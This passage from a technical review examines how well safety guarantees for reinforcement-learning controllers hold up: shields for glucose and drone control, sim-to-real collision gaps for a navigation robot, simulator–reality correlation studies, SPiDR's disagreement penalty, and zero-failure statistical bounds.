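Kwon, Lamp and Feng also prove a guarantee against low blood sugar. Suppose that, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the network never overestimates blood sugar by more than $\varepsilon$ during the next two hours. If the shield permits only actions with a predicted minimum of at least $70+\varepsilon$, then with the same probability

$$\text{true blood sugar}\ \ge\ \text{predicted blood sugar}-\varepsilon\ \ge\ (70+\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ =\ 70$$

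The shield's threshold is 80, so $\varepsilon$ is 10 mg/dL. The network's average error was 2.8, but the guarantee depends on how often the error exceeds 10. Kwon, Lamp and Feng warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions wrong, and a low average error on simulated data doesn't show how often such events happen to real patients.

The theorem also assumes a stricter shield than the one used in the experiments. The tested shield makes a dangerous action less likely but doesn't forbid it, and it stops checking predictions when blood sugar is between 60 and 80.

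Shields calculated from an exact model have the same dependence. Könighofer and colleagues describe the calculation for a drone on a grid. The calculation first marks every square where the drone would crash. It then repeatedly marks any square from which the environment could force the drone into a marked square, whatever the drone did. When no more squares qualify, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the drone on unmarked squares.

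In one square beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, but a south-west wind could carry it diagonally into the building either way, so the calculation marks the square as dangerous. If the model had left out the wind, flying north would have counted as safe. The proof would still be correct for the windless model, but the real drone could crash. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

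A guarantee can also allow more risk than its stated limit. In another of their examples, the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps should be at most 10 per cent. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10 per cent risk. Their shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a $1-0.9^4$, or 34 per cent, chance of reaching a bad state.

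### A navigation policy on a physical robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy's collisions in simulation with those of a physical robot. The paper's method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. The simulated robot crossed a 10-metre square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The researchers then ran 500 trials with a real robot in a laboratory with a matching layout.

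| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3 ± 4.9% | 90.0 ± 6.3% |
| Had a collision | 1.7 ± 4.9% | 8.0 ± 4.0% |
| States verified as safe, all episodes | 99.1 ± 0.6% | 99.2 ± 0.6% |
| States verified as safe, collision episodes | 94.4 ± 0.2% | 91.0 ± 2.2% |

A collision rate of 8.0 per cent in 500 trials is about 40 collisions. If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent. But He and colleagues trained with five seeds and describe the ± values as standard deviations across seeds. If the trials used five policies whose collision rates had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average policy's collision rate would be wider, from about 3 to 13 per cent.

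The simulated rate is less certain. Its ± value can't be a standard deviation across five seeds, because five collision rates that average 1.7 per cent can have a standard deviation of at most 3.8 percentage points. It is also unclear how many episodes the rate is based on. One collision in 60 episodes would give 1.7 per cent, with an interval from 0.04 to 8.9 per cent. The collision rate probably rose on the physical robot, but these data can't show that it rose nearly fivefold.

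The robot also changed, from a TurtleBot3 in simulation to a Clearpath Jackal in the laboratory. The gap therefore combines the effects of moving to the physical world and changing robots.

To check whether a state is safe, a program calculates the range of actions the policy could choose if its observations were slightly wrong. It then simulates nine of these actions for one control step and counts the state as safe if none causes a collision. The share of states verified as safe hardly changed, even though collisions appeared to become more common.

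He and colleagues conclude that the policy kept its verified safety margins on the physical robot. But their safety measure is an average over states, and one bad state is enough to cause a crash. Even in the real episodes that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of states counted as safe. The check also covers only one step ahead and uses a simple model of how the robot moves. He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the robot will avoid collisions over a whole trajectory.

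### How well simulation predicts real performance

Comparing many policies in both simulation and the real world gives a better idea of how far to trust a simulator. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this in an influential early study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a laboratory room to make a virtual copy, then tested nine navigation models in both. They ran each model three times on each of five routes in three room layouts, for a total of 810 runs, half of them on a physical robot.

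To measure agreement, they used the Pearson correlation between simulated scores $s_i$ and real scores $q_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The correlation for success rates was only 0.18 with essentially the settings of a public competition held that year. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

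One cause was that simulated robots slid along a wall when they hit it, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The physical robot stopped on contact. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose this setting from 22 combinations of sliding and simulated movement noise because it gave the highest correlation for the same nine models in the same room. The agreement might therefore be weaker for new models or other buildings. The success rate is also a weak measure of safety, because a robot could collide up to 40 times in an episode and still succeed.

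Later work confirms that simulator results track real performance much better when the simulator matches the task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between results on a standard benchmark and results on real robots across four tasks. The correlation was 0.895 for simulations built to resemble the real conditions. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reported a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight policies.

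A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated rates are accurate. If three policies collide in 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of simulated episodes and in 1, 2 and 3 per cent of real ones, the correlation is 1, but real collisions are ten times as common. The order may be enough for choosing between policies, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also measures ranking errors, giving more weight to those where the misordered policies differ more in real performance. But deciding whether a robot is safe enough to deploy requires knowing the actual collision rate.

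The most relevant evidence comes from *MANIGUARD* (2026), which measured safety violations as well as task success. It compared three robot-arm policies in four matched settings, giving 12 pairs of simulated and real results. Across these pairs, the correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the violation rate, so the violation rate in simulation did not predict the rate on the real robot. Simulation did reproduce some of the unsafe behaviour, such as one policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer, which happened both in simulation and on the real robot.

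With only twelve pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the violation correlation is wide. It runs from −0.51 to 0.63 if we treat the pairs as independent, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The interval for the task success correlation, 0.70 to 0.97, lies entirely above it. A simulator can therefore predict task success well but predict safety poorly, so researchers have to validate it separately for each.

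Some measurements of a manoeuvre can carry over from simulation to reality better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested a car that reverses and then spins round to face the direction of travel. The geometry of the turn matched the simulation, but the rate of turning matched only after an adjustment for speed, because the real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s.

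Researchers who have some real data can use a correlated simulator to get more precision from it. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated events from road tests in simulation and combined the two sets of measurements. The standard method, called a control variate, is

$$\hat\mu=\bar F_n-\beta\,(\bar G_n-\bar G_k)$$

$\bar F_n$ is the average real outcome of $n$ events, $\bar G_n$ is the average simulated outcome of the same events, and $\bar G_k$ is the average over a much larger set of simulated events. If the $n$ events were unusually easy in simulation, the formula corrects the real average for this. With the best $\beta$ and unlimited simulation, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of an event. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the number of real trials needed by 64 per cent, but a correlation of 0.09 reduces it by less than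 1 per cent.

### Penalising states where simulators disagree

Training can also take the simulator's errors into account. A common technique, domain randomization, trains the policy in many versions of a simulator with different friction, mass and other properties. It keeps the average cost across these versions below the limit, but the real robot may be worse than average. Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that for a policy $\pi$

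$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average discounted cost across the simulators, $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state, and $L$ measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is $99L$, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

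Nobody can measure $D$ without data from the real system. SPiDR instead uses the disagreement between $n$ simulators and adds it to the cost during training:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\bigl(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\bigr)$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state predicted by simulator $i$. If some simulators predict that a robot will stumble and others that it will keep its balance, the penalty is high, and the policy learns to avoid the situation.

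SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and a four-legged robot, with ten. On both robots, domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both settings. With SPiDR, the four-legged robot completed every trial without falling. A rival method designed for robustness succeeded in only 12 per cent of trials. On the race car, SPiDR also performed better than domain randomization, because driving more slowly kept the car from overshooting the target.

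SPiDR's safety guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the real discrepancy. The penalty is based on how much the simulators' predictions differ, which reflects the properties that the designers chose to vary. If none of the simulators includes people, they can all predict that a corridor is clear, and the penalty will be close to zero. SPiDR can still help when the simulators omit something. In a simulated racing task where the training simulator lacked some of the test environment's physics, it was the only one of four methods to meet the limit. But that result depends on the missing physics mattering where the simulators' predictions already differed, or where caution helped anyway.

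### How much a run without failures proves

Ten trials without a fall are encouraging, but they leave room for a high failure rate. Suppose a policy fails in each episode independently with probability $p$. The probability of no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

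For ten trials, the exact limit is 26 per cent. To support a claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, a team needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure (from $3/n=0.0001$). If one episode fails, the team needs about 47,000 in total, with no further failures. If the team changes the policy to fix the problem, it has to start the count again.

Physical tests on this scale are rarely practical. Kadian and colleagues' robot took about six minutes per episode, so 30,000 episodes would take about 3,000 hours. A fast simulator can run that many easily, but the episodes have to be independent. If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, running 500 layouts 60 times each gives only 500 independent episodes, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

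The bound also applies only to the simulated conditions. Let $q$ be the share of real episodes that involve a condition missing from the simulator, such as a glass door. Even if the simulator is accurate otherwise, the overall failure rate is

$$p_{\text{deployed}}=(1-q)\,p_{\text{sim}}+q\,p_{\text{missing}}$$

Suppose 1 per cent of episodes involve a glass door and the robot fails in a tenth of those. These failures alone amount to 10 per 10,000 episodes overall, ten times the rate that the 30,000 clean episodes seemed to rule out. Running more simulated episodes reduces only the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$.

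### Agents that keep learning after deployment

The bound assumes a fixed policy, but some agents keep learning after deployment. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue that common experimental practices give a misleading picture of such agents.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White distinguish two purposes for using a simulator. A researcher may want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the best Go player, or to use it as a proxy for learning in deployment. In deployment there is only one environment, the agent can't jump back to an earlier state, and every mistake has consequences. An experiment that runs many copies of the simulator at once, resets the agent to chosen states or discards bad tuning runs therefore measures learning that a deployed agent couldn't do. Vandergrift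 and colleagues ask researchers to state which purpose they have and keep to the restrictions it implies.

Small experiments illustrate the argument. PQN, an algorithm known for its speed, was much slower on a miniature Atari game with one copy of the simulator than with 128. Starting some Mountain Car episodes from random states helped PPO learn a better final policy, but random starts are normally impossible in deployment. For two other algorithms, returns were higher in separate test episodes than during learning because the test episodes left out exploratory actions.

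The argument is even stronger for safety than for reward. The short benchmark check described earlier included 48 tuning runs, and if a physical robot had done that learning, every collision in those runs would have been real. Test episodes without exploration can also leave out the harm caused by exploratory actions during learning. Restarting agents in rarely visited states worked well in the four-rooms experiments, but a deployed robot could use that method only if someone carried it to those places.

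Vandergrift, Elelimy and White argue that the purpose of an experiment is not always clear from context. Their example is Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to play Minecraft. It learns its own model of the game, which would be unnecessary if the aim were only to solve the simulator, yet it trained on 64 copies at once. They also argue that even if researchers should use whatever gives the fastest progress and deal with deployment later, they can still say which parts of a method depend on a simulator, so that others know what to change.

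The evidence that this confusion causes harm is weaker. The practitioner who picks PQN and is disappointed is hypothetical, and the authors concede that the gap between test and learning returns in their experiment was not that big. Their experiments show that the practices change results, but do not measure how often anyone has drawn a wrong conclusion from those results.

They also set aside the case where researchers train a policy in a simulator of the real task and then deploy it, as in SPiDR and the work of He and colleagues. Parallel copies and resets do no harm there, because the mistakes happen in simulation and only the finished policy runs on the robot. Judging such a policy requires its final cost and evidence that the simulator is accurate. For an agent that will learn after deployment, the more relevant number is the cost it accumulates while learning in a single environment,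 including the cost of any tuning.
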